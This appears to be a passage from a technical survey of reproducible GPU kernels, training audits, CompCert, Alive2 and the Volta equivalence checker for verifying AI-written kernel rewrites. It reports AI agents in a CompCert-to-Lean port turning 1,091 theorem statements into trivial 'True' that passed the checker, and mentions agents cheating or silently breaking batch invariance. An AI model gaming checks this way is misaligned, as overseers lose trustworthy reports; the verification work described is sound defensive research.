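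*Vosti* (2026) points out that a batch-invariant kernel cannot correct wrong inputs, so repeatable runs also depend on the scheduler and the cache, which determine the tokens, positions and stored values that reach each kernel. Batch-invariant modes can also have bugs. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by monishver11, examines a vLLM test that compares answers generated with and without speculative decoding, a technique that checks several proposed tokens at once. With batch invariance turned on, the answers should always match, but on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs they sometimes didn't.

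Training frameworks also offer deterministic modes, mainly for debugging. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes low-overhead reproducibility, which comes from fixing random seeds, from bitwise determinism, which also restricts which kernels can run. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* estimates that its mode lowers throughput by 10–30%, and more if a reward model must also be deterministic, and advises users to leave the mode off in production. vLLM's *Reproducibility* guide for reinforcement learning tells users to uninstall FlashAttention-3 and to fix the algorithm that GPUs use to combine their results.

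vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that a run in which the TorchTitan training framework matched the sampling engine bit for bit was 2.4 times slower than an ordinary one. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) reduced the overhead to 25% in a 50-step test on eight H100 GPUs. It makes the trainer and the sampling engine follow one specification of every detail that affects rounding.

### Changing the number of GPUs

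Large models run on several GPUs, and a batch-invariant kernel may still return different bits when the number of GPUs changes. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of a matrix multiplication. If the GPUs split the summed dimension, each holds a partial sum, and these partial sums must be added.

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents kernels called TBIK, which use one fixed binary tree of additions for the whole sum. With eight partial sums, two GPUs would each combine four and then add their results, while four GPUs would each combine two and then add their results in pairs. Both arrangements perform the same additions, so they return the same bits.

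A fixed order stops engineers from choosing the fastest arrangement for each job. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, found that this can reduce training throughput by up to 91%. Sometimes the trainer and the sampling engine can't use the same order, for example when the trainer splits a long response among GPUs according to its final length, which isn't determined until the sampling engine finishes generating it.

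They also tested whether keeping the engines nearly equal would be enough. They took two bit-identical runs and, in one of them, changed one number at the start of the model by a single rounding unit. The log-probabilities of later tokens then differed between the runs by 69–91% as much as they do between two unmodified engines. Making one kernel slightly more accurate is therefore unlikely to bring two engines into close agreement.

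UniMatch avoids the need for a common order of addition. It gives each GPU complete outputs to compute where possible, so the GPUs only have to put their results side by side. Elsewhere it converts partial results to integers on a shared scale before adding them. Integer addition is associative, so every order gives the same total. In tests on two models with 30 to 35 billion parameters, training steps took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with the unmodified engines.

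Reaching this speed took about 43,000 lines of new code, written for one generation of NVIDIA GPUs. The guarantee covers the probabilities that both engines compute but not all of training, because the gradients for attention can still change with the arrangement of GPUs.

### Changing the hardware

The same library call can return different bits on different GPUs. According to *FMT* (2026), a paper on image compression, cuBLAS guarantees identical results only when the GPUs have the same architecture and number of cores, the library version is the same, and the work runs in one stream. In the paper's tests, an RTX 3090 could not exactly decode images that an RTX 4090 had compressed with larger neural networks, which used cuBLAS. Decoding worked with smaller networks, which used their own kernels.

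A kernel with a fixed order can avoid this problem. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested such kernels on seven matrix multiplications and got identical bits across three NVIDIA GPU models. Converting the inputs to fp32 and calling cuBLAS never gave identical bits on all three.

Fixing the order of operations isn't enough to make results match across vendors, because their low-precision matrix units round intermediate results differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses this by reproducing the arithmetic of NVIDIA's matrix units bit for bit on a CPU. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to avoid intermediate rounding.

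Their method works for MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which 32 numbers share a scale. Before scaling, each number is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, and the scale is a power of two. All the numbers in a row are therefore whole multiples of some small unit. If two rows contain the integers aₖ and bₖ in their respective units, their dot product is a known power of two times Σaₖbₖ. Now suppose that

Σ|aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴.

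Every partial sum is then an integer smaller than 2²⁴, which fp32 can hold exactly. As long as the exponents stay in range, no addition needs rounding, so adding the terms in any order on any suitable GPU gives the same result.

Calculating that sum for every output would take as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum instead records a few statistics for each row, such as the largest |bₖ| and the total of the |aₖ|. The product of those two numbers is an upper bound on the sum. If this bound and some tighter ones all fail, CertiSum recomputes the output with slower, exact arithmetic. It sends attention and most weight-gradient calculations straight to exact kernels, because they rarely pass the check.

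Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. The losses, final weights and optimizer states were identical on both. With the vendors' ordinary libraries, the losses differed from the first step onward, typically by 0.75% on web text and at one point by 13%.

The table's figures for TBIK and for NVIDIA's training framework, Megatron Core, come from a survey in *CertiSum*. The overheads are only roughly comparable because each group used its own models and baseline.

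| System | What can change without affecting the bits | Reported extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | nothing; only exact repeats match | 2% |
| verl | nothing; only exact repeats match | 10–30% lower throughput |
| Thinking Machines Lab | batch size | 62% more time after improvements |
| TBIK | batch size, number of tensor-parallel GPUs | 22–63% |
| UniMatch | batch size, arrangement of GPUs (forward pass) | −2% to 4% |
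| CertiSum | batch size, arrangement of GPUs, vendor | 11.8–60.5% |

### Re-running someone else's training

Bitwise repeatability also lets one party check another's work. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a client who pays two companies to run the same training program and gets back different weights. The client could settle the dispute by repeating the training, but hired the companies because that was too expensive.

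Verde narrows the dispute to one small calculation. Each company saves checkpoints during training and sends a referee a hash of each one, which is a short fingerprint of its contents. The referee finds the first checkpoint on which they disagree. Both companies then rerun the training between that checkpoint and the previous one, saving checkpoints more often. They repeat this until they find the first training step with different results. Next, they send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operator in that step. The referee finds the first operator on which the companies disagree and, if they agree on its inputs, runs it to see whose output is right.

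With 20 checkpoints per round, each company reruns less than 6% of the training. The client gets the correct result if at least one company is honest. Cryptographic proofs don't need that assumption, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

The method fails if two honest companies get different bits because they own different GPUs. Arun and colleagues therefore built RepOps, a library of reproducible operators. Its matrix multiplication computes many outputs in parallel but adds the products for each output one at a time, in a fixed order. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines.

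The 2025 version worked only in fp32 and on one GPU at a time. It added 67% to the training time of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 GPU and 374% on the older T4.

Gensyn, the company behind Verde, later used RepOps for a complete training run. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for about a month. They published the data, regular checkpoints and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on a consumer NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary CPU or a Mac and compare the result.

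To make this possible, they had to control more than the order of addition:

- Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. RepOps always rounds twice.
- Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero. RepOps makes every other device do the same.
- Different devices produce different random numbers from the same seed. RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.
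- The order of the training data normally depends on the number of GPUs. OPEN-1B uses one fixed sequence.

OPEN-1B trained 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than an ordinary PyTorch version in bf16, even though it did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit integers. The overhead is much larger than in the Verde tests, probably because those tests compared RepOps with fp32 code, while the bf16 version could use the GPU's fastest matrix hardware.

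This kind of audit can show that the published code and data produced the published weights, but not that the code is correct, because a bug in a RepOps kernel would give every auditor the same wrong bits. Requiring identical bits also makes later optimization harder. If an agent speeds up a kernel by changing its reduction order, the new kernel will fail the audit even if it is more accurate.

### What a repeatable reference adds to an equivalence check

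With a deterministic reference, a tester can run the old and new kernels on the same inputs, GPU and library versions, and attribute any bitwise difference to the rewrite. If the new kernel contains no atomic additions but its output changes between repeated runs, it may well have a data race, although some races will not show up this way.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) uses bitwise comparison to debug large training runs at ByteDance. This can catch errors that engineers might miss with the common method of comparing the loss or the size of the gradients between two runs, because one faulty operation among millions of correct ones may barely change either number.

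Most fast kernels change the reduction order, so they can fail a bitwise test against the reference even when they add the same products. A kernel that skips the last product can fail the same test. To tell the two apart, the tester still needs a tolerance or a proof, and some proofs about floating-point values require a fixed reduction order. Making the reference deterministic removes only the part of the tolerance that allowed for the reference's variation between runs.

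A wrong kernel can also be repeatable. The softmax kernel that fills its output with zeros returns the same result at every batch size and on every GPU. If a trainer and a sampling engine share a faulty kernel, their outputs can match bit for bit and still be wrong.

Batch invariance needs a separate test after each rewrite. An agent told to speed up a batch-invariant kernel might let the tile size depend on the batch again, and a test at a single batch size would not reveal the change. The test, which doesn't need a reference, should run the same row in batches of many sizes and require identical bits.

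Exact accumulation makes bitwise tests more useful. If two kernels add the same MXFP4 products without intermediate rounding, the order of addition cannot change the result, so a correct reordering passes. A kernel that skips a product fails on any input where the missing product changes the final rounded value. But both kernels must round their inputs and outputs at the same points. A rewrite that changes the formula, such as subtracting a different number before exponentiating in a softmax, can be correct and still return different bits.

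## CompCert and Alive2: proving a compiler or checking each compilation

A repeatable kernel is easier to test, but a test covers only the inputs that someone runs. Compiler researchers have worked for decades on guarantees that cover every input. Like an AI agent that rewrites kernels, an optimizing compiler has to make a program faster without changing its results. One way to trust a compiler is to prove, once, that it never changes a program's meaning. Translation validation instead checks each program the compiler produces.

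### CompCert's theorem

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its *Context and motivations* page traces the idea of proving a compiler correct to 1967, when researchers published a proof for a compiler of arithmetic expressions. CompCert applied the idea to a language used for real software. The version in Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) translates a large subset of C into PowerPC assembly code. Its developers wrote the compiler and the proof in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. In a proof assistant, people write definitions and proofs, and a small core program checks every step.

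The theorem is about a program's behaviours, meaning what an outside observer could see: its inputs and outputs in order, and whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong. Let S be the C program and T the assembly code. If S has no undefined behaviour and CompCert successfully compiles it to T, then

behaviours(T) ⊆ behaviours(S).

Researchers call this relation "refinement". T's behaviours need only be a subset of S's because C leaves some choices to the compiler. For example, C does not specify which function runs first in `f() + g()`. If both functions print something, S has two possible behaviours, and T may keep just one of them.

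Undefined behaviour covers errors such as reading past the end of an array, after which the C standard allows anything to happen. The other condition, that compilation succeeds, allows CompCert to stop with an error message instead of compiling a program. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so only using CompCert can show that it is useful. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, used it to compile the SQLite database, about 230,000 lines of code, and the compiled program passed their tests.

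CompCert translates a program in many small passes through a series of intermediate languages, each with precise rules for how a program takes one step. The developers prove a pass correct with a simulation proof. They define when a state of the program before the pass matches a state of the program after it, then show that matching states lead to matching states with the same visible events.

Suppose a pass replaces

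x = 2; y = x + 3;

with

x = 2; y = 5;

Two states match if both programs have reached the same instruction and all their variables are equal. After the first instruction, x is 2 in both programs. The second instruction therefore sets y to 5 in both, and the states still match. The general proof extends this argument to every program the pass could receive.

Refinement, unlike agreement within a tolerance, is transitive, so the proofs for the separate passes combine into one theorem about the whole compiler.

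### The trusted base and the Csmith test

CompCert's proof begins after the compiler parses the C program and ends before it prints the assembly code. The trusted base therefore includes the unverified software that runs before and after that span, from the preprocessor to the linker. It also includes the proof's definitions of C and assembly language, the core of Rocq, and the tools that turn the Rocq code into a working compiler.

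A test in 2011 suggested that the proof eliminates a common kind of bug. Csmith generates random C programs without undefined behaviour, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. Fuzzers like it have found hundreds of bugs in compilers such as GCC and LLVM. Csmith's developers reported that, after about six CPU-years of testing, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors. Csmith had earlier found such errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover.

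According to Wang and colleagues, the first verified version of CompCert had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years. They found that code compiled by GCC ran in about 20% less time than code compiled by CompCert on 29 small programs, and in less than half the time on a particle-transport program. On SQLite, the two compilers' code ran at almost the same speed.

### An unverified optimizer with a verified checker

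CompCert's developers did not directly prove every part of the compiler correct. One pass, register allocation, decides which variables to keep in the processor's few registers at each moment. Good allocators use complicated heuristics, so a proof about them would be long and need revision whenever someone improved the heuristics.

Checking a register allocation is much easier than finding a good one. A checker can go through the code and track which variable each register holds. If the allocator assigns another value to register 1 while the program still needs the variable in it, the checker will reach an instruction that reads the wrong value and reject the allocation.

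CompCert therefore runs an unverified allocator and passes its output to a verified validator. The developers proved one theorem about the validator. If it accepts an old program P and a new program P′, then

behaviours(P′) ⊆ behaviours(P).

If the validator rejects the register allocator's output, compilation stops. A bug in the allocator can make compilation fail or produce slow code, but it cannot make CompCert return a wrong program.

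This arrangement suits an AI optimizer because the theorem does not depend on where P′ came from. The validator's answer is just as reliable when a language model produces P′ through confused reasoning or an attempt to cheat.

A validator accepts only the kinds of change it can analyse. One built for register allocation can track how variables move between registers, but it would reject a correct program whose loop had been restructured. Researchers have written validators for a few other specific optimizations and proved some of them correct. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) note in *Alive2* that this is harder for general-purpose validators. An agent free to change anything would need a validator of that kind.

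Wang and colleagues used this division of labour in 2026 when they ported CompCert from Rocq to Lean, another proof assistant. One person directed many AI agents, and the port took about six weeks. Its new register allocator has no proof of its own, because the verified validator checks its output.

They then gave OpenAI's GPT-6-astra 24 hours of working time to make the compiled programs faster. The model added three optimizations and proved them correct. Two of them copy sections of code so that later passes can simplify each copy. These two share a proof that holds for any choice of which copies the program runs, so the model could adjust the heuristics that make this choice without proving anything new.

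The 29 small programs ran in 11.7% less time than with the original CompCert, though compilation took about twice as long. The model had tuned its changes on those same programs, so other programs may speed up less.

The port also showed that a proof checker can't detect a mistranslated theorem statement. The agents translated the statements first and left most of the proofs for later. The first audit found that 1,091 statements had become "True", which is trivial to prove. The code had still compiled, and Lean would have accepted proofs of all 1,091 if nobody had compared the statements with the originals.

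### Checking each compilation

Most compilers are too large and change too often for a full proof. LLVM, the open-source compiler framework behind Clang, Rust and Swift, has about 2.6 million lines of C++. Triton also uses LLVM to generate GPU code for each thread.

Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced translation validation in 1998, and George Necula applied it to the GCC compiler in 2000. According to Lopes and colleagues, early tools could check only transformations that left the program's loops and branches unchanged. Later tools accepted hints from the compiler about how the original and transformed programs correspond. The hints need not be correct, because the validator checks them too.

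Alive2 is a translation validator for LLVM that needs no hints. It compares a function before and after optimization in LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), the language in which LLVM does most of its optimizing. It either proves that the optimized function refines the original or produces an input on which it does not.

Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that they check refinement instead of equivalence because compilers often change a program's meaning in allowed ways. LLVM has a special value called poison for this purpose. An addition marked `nsw` ("no signed wrap") returns poison if the result is too large or too small for its type. The optimizer can then assume that no overflow happens and replace the test x + 1 > x with "true". For 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127, the two differ at x = 127, where the original returns poison. The replacement is still correct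 because any value refines poison.

If the original function returns an ordinary value, the new function must return the same value and must not introduce poison.

### A wrong integer sum

One bug that Alive2 found in LLVM involved adding four 8-bit integers. The original code added them from left to right, with every addition marked `nsw`:

((a + b) + c) + d.

LLVM replaced this with vector instructions that do two additions at once:

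(a + c) + (b + d).

It kept the `nsw` mark on the new additions. This is unsafe because the intermediate sums are different, even though ordinary integer addition is associative.

Alive2 turns both functions into logical formulas. For each intermediate result, it keeps one expression for the value and another for whether that value is poison. It then passes the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers and bits can be satisfied. For this example, the question is roughly whether there are 8-bit integers a, b, c and d such that

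- a + b, a + b + c and a + b + c + d all lie between −128 and 127, and
- a + c or b + d does not.

One solution is a = 100, b = −100, c = 100 and d = −100. The original computes 0, then 100, then 0. The new code computes 100 + 100 = 200, which overflows, so it returns poison where the original returned 0.

LLVM's developers fixed the bug by removing the `nsw` mark. Without it, addition wraps around, so 200 becomes −56, −200 becomes 56, and the total is 0 again. If the solver finds no solution, the optimization is correct for every input, because the formulas cover all inputs.

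This guarantee is weaker for code with loops, because Alive2 replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and ignores any run that would need more. Two copies are enough for many optimizations, but if LLVM turns 32 iterations of a loop into one vector operation, Alive2 needs at least 64 copies of the original body to check two iterations of the new loop.

### Bugs found in LLVM

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own tests. LLVM passed those tests because they mostly compare its output with the text a developer expected. Alive2 found 121 refinement violations, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. The researchers reported 47 new bugs. By the time the paper appeared, they and LLVM's developers had fixed 28 of them, seven with patches the researchers wrote.

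Some of the disagreements were about what LLVM's language means. The researchers identified at least five possible rules for how one instruction handles poison, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. A validator needs a precise definition of the language, and writing that definition exposed gaps in LLVM's documentation.

Alive2 can miss bugs. Lopes and colleagues tested it on 36 randomly chosen bugs that other people had reported, and it found 29. Five of the seven misses came from a simplifying assumption about memory. One involved an infinite loop, and one would have needed about 65,000 loop iterations to appear.

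It also leaves many functions undecided. While LLVM compiled SQLite, its optimizations changed about 12,200 functions that Alive2 then tried to check:

| Result | Functions |
|---|---|
| Proved correct | 2,314 |
| Violated refinement | 38 |
| Ran out of time or memory | 2,202 |
| Used features that Alive2 did not support | 7,543 |

Extending the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%.

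Relying on a positive answer from Alive2 also means trusting its 23,000 lines of C++, the SMT solver Z3, and part of LLVM. While building Alive2, the researchers found six bugs that could make Z3 return a wrong answer. Alive2 does not meet the de Bruijn criterion because it produces no proof that a small independent program could check.

*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a language model write the proof. Its tool, Trivet, generates an outline in Lean, the model fills in the difficult steps, and Lean checks the result. Trivet proved all 74 correct transformations in the test set and refuted 73 of 74 incorrect ones. Alive2 succeeded on 20 of 30 correct transformations with fixed integer sizes and no loops. Trivet can also prove a transformation for integers of every size at once, though it handles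 only a restricted class of loops.

### arm-tv: from LLVM to machine instructions

Alive2 compares two functions in LLVM IR, so it does not check the last stage of compilation, which turns IR into instructions for a particular processor. In LLVM, this stage has about a million lines of code and performs many optimizations of its own. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) presents arm-tv, a tool that checks this stage for 64-bit ARM processors.

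arm-tv lets LLVM compile a function to ARM assembly, then translates the assembly back into LLVM IR. For this it can use ARM's own machine-readable description of each instruction, or definitions that the researchers wrote by hand. A modified version of Alive2 then checks whether the result refines the original function.

The researchers found 45 previously unknown bugs in which LLVM silently produced wrong code, and LLVM's developers have fixed most of them. One bug affected code that replaces a single byte in a 16-byte vector stored in memory. If the position is outside the vector, the result is poison under LLVM's rules, but the program still must not access other memory. LLVM had reduced the operation to one instruction that wrote a byte at the position without checking it. A position of 500 would overwrite unrelated data, and an attacker who controlled the position might be able to exploit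 that. LLVM now keeps only the last four bits of the position, so the write stays inside the vector.

An ordinary test would catch this only if it used a bad position and the damage caused a visible failure. A related bug read memory outside a vector instead of writing there, which would be even harder to notice.

### Alive2 as a check on a language model

Because Alive2 does not depend on how LLVM works internally, it can check a language model's rewrites in the same way. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used Alive2 both to train a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen and to check its output. The model read an unoptimized LLVM function and wrote a faster one. During training, it earned more reward for code that Alive2 proved correct, and later only if that code was also faster. When Alive2 does not prove a rewrite correct, the system keeps the original function.

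The researchers tested the model on 4,386 functions:

| Alive2's result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and changed | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Correct, but an exact copy of the input | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Wrong | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Not valid code | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Undecided | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The model's overall pass rate of 73.2% before training was misleading because most of the passing outputs were unchanged copies of the input. Even a perfect equivalence checker would accept such copies, so a pass rate is informative only alongside a measure of improvement.

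Wrong answers became slightly more common after training, but the model was also attempting far more changes. Among the changed functions that Alive2 could classify as correct or incorrect, the share of incorrect ones fell from about 20% to 6%. That error rate is still too high to use the model's output without checking it, even though the model had trained against the checker.

The researchers estimated that the trained model's code ran 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for LLVM's own pass for the same kind of optimization. They calculated both figures by adding up LLVM's estimated cost for each instruction and did not time the programs.

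The rate of undecided cases is low partly because the test set excluded long functions and any for which Alive2 could not verify LLVM's own optimization. Most cases were undecided on SQLite, whose functions were not filtered this way.

More ambitious rewrites pass verification less often. Fang and colleagues cite LLM-Vectorizer, an earlier system in which a language model rewrote code to use vector instructions. Alive2 verified 38% of the model's attempts and showed that some rewrites were wrong even though they had passed tests on sample inputs. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) proposes adding runtime checks for cases that Alive2 cannot decide.

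### Why GPU kernels are different

CompCert's theorem would rule out most of the rewrites that make GPU kernels fast. As *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* notes, CompCert has a verified definition of floating-point arithmetic, and its optimizations preserve that arithmetic exactly. In fp32, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, so a C program that computes it must return 0. Moving the 1 to the end would change the result to 1 and violate the theorem. CompCert therefore has to keep the programmer's order of addition, which fast GPU kernels usually change.

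Alive2 is just as strict by default. It found a bug in which LLVM removed an addition of +0.0 after a multiplication. Floating point has two zeros, and −0.0 + 0.0 equals +0.0, so without the addition the function could return −0.0, which the original never did.

One way to allow reordering is to give the original program more behaviours. LLVM's "fast-math" flags let a programmer permit changes such as reordering a sum. If the original program allows every order, a new program that uses any one of them is a refinement.

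This stops correct kernels from failing, but it also lets inaccurate ones pass. For the bf16 sum of 1,024 ones, both 1,024 and 256 would count as correct. The solver also has to cover many more possibilities, since there are over 34 million ways to add just ten numbers in pairs. MLIR-TV, a validator for the intermediate languages that deep-learning compilers use, replaces floating-point arithmetic and long sums with looser approximations so that the solver can finish. As a result, it may fail to verify a correct program.

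Threads cause a separate problem. CompCert and Alive2 both treat a program as one sequence of steps, and LLVM IR represents a GPU kernel as the code for a single thread. But the kernel's result depends on all its threads together.

Suppose an agent reverses the order in which threads handle the outputs, so that thread 0 computes the last output instead of the first. The kernel as a whole still writes the same values to the same places. But a tool that compares the code for thread 0 before and after the change will detect that the thread writes to a different location and report an error.

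The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A barrier does nothing in a single-threaded program because there are no other threads to wait for. A definition of program behaviour with only one thread therefore permits removing the barrier from the softmax kernel, although doing so creates a data race.

Finally, kernels often contain very long loops. The KernelBench matrix-vector task adds about a million products for each output, far more than Alive2 could unroll.

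### Is there a verified compiler for GPUs?

As of November 2026, no compiler for GPU kernels appears to have a theorem like CompCert's, but researchers have built several of the parts such a compiler would need. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* lists formal work on how GPU memory behaves, on the meaning of GPU assembly code, and on translating tensor programs into simpler ones.

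The closest system is probably OptiGPU, which de Castelnau presents in *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026). A programmer writes a simple CPU program, proves it correct and then chooses a series of transformations that turn it into CUDA code. OptiGPU checks that the proof still holds after each transformation, so the programmer doesn't have to prove the long, optimized version directly. The related system Kuiper does require that direct proof.

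In two case studies, de Castelnau derived a matrix transpose and a parallel sum that use the same techniques as handwritten CUDA. But OptiGPU takes its rules for reasoning about GPUs as axioms, and de Castelnau leaves proving them sound to future work. OptiGPU does not yet support tensor cores, atomic operations or asynchronous instructions, which the fastest kernels need. It also produces only CUDA source code, which NVIDIA's compiler still has to compile.

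That last step is a problem for everyone who works on NVIDIA GPUs, because ptxas, the closed tool that turns PTX into machine code, also optimizes the code. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) proves that several handwritten kernels compute the right function over the reals, but the proofs have to assume that ptxas and the hardware are correct. An equivalent of arm-tv could in principle check ptxas's output, but it would need a precise description of NVIDIA's machine instructions, like the one ARM publishes for its processors.

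There is also a gap below the compiler, because formal models of GPUs usually describe an abstract machine that nobody has proved to match real hardware (Lee 2026, *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation*). Lee's thesis presents a GPU design with a machine-checked proof, but the design is new, and today's AI models don't run on it.

*AI as a Compiler* (2026) replaces the later stages of the Triton compiler with a language model that writes PTX directly. The model may produce different code each time, so no general theorem can cover the compiler, and each output needs its own check. The paper defines a correct output as one that is free of memory errors and races and carries out the intended arithmetic, in any order. Volta, which Driscoll and colleagues describe as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels, makes this kind of comparison.

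## Volta: comparing two GPU kernels over the real numbers

Volta works out a formula for each number that two GPU kernels return, then checks whether the formulas agree for all real inputs. Driscoll and colleagues designed it for rewrites that checkers for CPU code mostly reject, such as adding numbers in a different order or dividing the work differently among threads.

### From code to formulas

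The user gives Volta the PTX code of both kernels, the number of threads, and the sizes and memory locations of the inputs and outputs. Volta then executes each kernel symbolically. It replaces each input number with a symbol such as x₁, and every instruction builds a larger expression. If one register holds x₁ and another holds x₂, adding them produces the expression x₁ + x₂.

Driscoll and colleagues illustrate this with softmax on four scores. For the naive kernel, in which four threads share their exponentials through an array in shared memory, Volta obtains

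yᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / S, with S = e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + e^(x₃) + e^(x₄).

The second kernel uses online softmax, the one-pass method in FlashAttention. Each thread keeps a running maximum m and a running total d:

```
m = -infinity
d = 0
for each score v:
    new_m = max(m, v)
    d = d * exp(m - new_m) + exp(v - new_m)
    m = new_m
y[i] = exp(x[i] - m) / d
```

After the first score, m is x₁ and d is 1. Write M₂, M₃ and M₄ for the maximum of the first two, three and four scores. At the end of the loop, Volta has

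d = ((e^(x₁−M₂) + e^(x₂−M₂)) · e^(M₂−M₃) + e^(x₃−M₃)) · e^(M₃−M₄) + e^(x₄−M₄),

and yᵢ = e^(xᵢ−M₄) / d. This looks nothing like the first formula, and Volta has to establish that the two are equal.

### One schedule in place of trillions

A GPU can run the threads in almost any order between barriers. In the naive softmax, each thread executes six statements after the barrier, and the four threads' statements can interleave in about 2.3 trillion ways. Volta tries only one of them, running each thread in turn until it finishes or reaches a barrier. A barrier opens once all the threads that share it have arrived.

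Volta records which threads have read and written each memory address. A thread may read an address only if it has passed a barrier with the last writer since that write. To write there, it must also have passed a barrier with every thread that has read the address. A thread needs no barrier to use values it wrote earlier, but any other access that breaks these rules is a data race.

Suppose someone deletes the barrier from the naive softmax. The first thread stores its exponential and immediately reads the second thread's entry. When Volta reaches the second thread, that thread writes to the same entry with no barrier between the read and the write, so Volta reports a race. If all the unfinished threads are waiting at barriers that cannot open, Volta reports a deadlock.

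One schedule is enough because execution is confluent. If two runs start in the same state but schedule the threads differently, they can always continue to a common state. So if one schedule finishes without a race or deadlock, every schedule finishes with the same formulas.

The proof starts with single steps. If two threads can each take a step, and the steps access different addresses or only read, the result is the same in either order. If the steps conflict, Volta's rules report a race. Driscoll and colleagues combine these steps to cover whole runs, and they checked this argument in the proof assistant Agda. They also prove, on paper, that Volta misses no race within the thread block it runs and that every race it reports can happen. The Agda proof is about a small model language, so it does not cover bugs in Volta's own code.

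Confluence requires that tensor values never determine which branch a thread takes, which address it uses, or whether it reaches a barrier. Otherwise, different inputs could lead to different memory accesses, and one symbolic run could not cover them all.

### When are two formulas equal?

For softmax, multiplying out the brackets is enough. The first term of d becomes

e^(x₁−M₂) · e^(M₂−M₃) · e^(M₃−M₄) = e^(x₁−M₄),

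because M₂ and M₃ cancel. The other terms simplify in the same way, so d = e^(−M₄) · S. The factor e^(−M₄) also appears in the numerator of yᵢ, where it cancels, leaving e^(xᵢ)/S.

Volta needs a procedure that works for other kernels too. It rewrites each output as a fraction and, where necessary, cross-multiplies, so that the question becomes whether some expression of the form

p₁(x)·e^(h₁(x)) + … + pₘ(x)·e^(hₘ(x))

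is zero for every x. Here the p's and h's are polynomials. Volta groups terms with the same exponent and moves any constant in an exponent into the coefficient, so that e^(x+1) becomes e · e^x. Driscoll and colleagues prove that the whole expression is then zero everywhere only if each of the coefficients p₁ to pₘ is zero. Checking that is ordinary algebra.

For one variable, the proof starts by dividing the expression by the exponential that grows fastest as x increases, say e^(hₘ(x)). The other terms then shrink to zero, even when multiplied by their polynomials, leaving only pₘ(x). Since the whole expression is always zero, pₘ(x) must also approach zero. Only the zero polynomial does that, so that term disappears, and the same argument removes the others one by one. For several variables, the proof applies this result along a randomly chosen line.

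The theorem doesn't cover maximums. The softmax example is unaffected because M₂, M₃ and M₄ would cancel whatever their values were. Volta sorts the arguments of each maximum and merges nested ones, but it doesn't split the problem into cases by which argument is larger, so it could fail to recognize a less direct identity such as max(x, y) + min(x, y) = x + y. The theorem also excludes an exponential inside another exponential, which arises when one softmax feeds into the next.

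A general-purpose solver can fail on these formulas. Driscoll and colleagues tested Z3, the SMT solver that Alive2 uses, on single outputs from each benchmark. Z3 decided the cases from sums, convolutions and matrix products in 50 milliseconds or less. For the three FlashAttention kernels, it ran for more than five minutes and returned "unknown", even with the rule e^x · e^y = e^(x+y) added.

### Kernels that Volta accepted and rejected

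The tests covered kernels written by hand, by compilers and by language models. The main results, with the total time for each comparison, were:

| New kernels | Reference | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 parallel sums from an NVIDIA tutorial | the tutorial's first version | equivalent | under 0.01 s |
| 3 faster sums from the same tutorial | none needed | data race | about 0.001 s |
| 6 matrix products from another tutorial | that tutorial's first version | equivalent | about 2 min |
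| 3 versions of FlashAttention | plain attention on one thread | equivalent | 158–163 s |
| 1 AI-written convolution | simple convolution | equivalent | 46 s |
| 3 matrix products by Claude Code | simple matrix product | equivalent | 42–53 s |

The three rejected sums are the ones that rely on threads in a warp staying in step. Volta also flagged the original versions of five kernels from OpenMM, a molecular simulation library, and Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training library. Developers had already found and fixed races in these kernels, and Volta did not flag the fixed versions.

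The AI-written convolution came from Stanford researchers, who had a language model optimize it over 13 rounds until it ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. It uses NVIDIA's matrix units, called tensor cores, and contains nearly three times as many PTX instructions as its reference, which makes it hard to review by eye.

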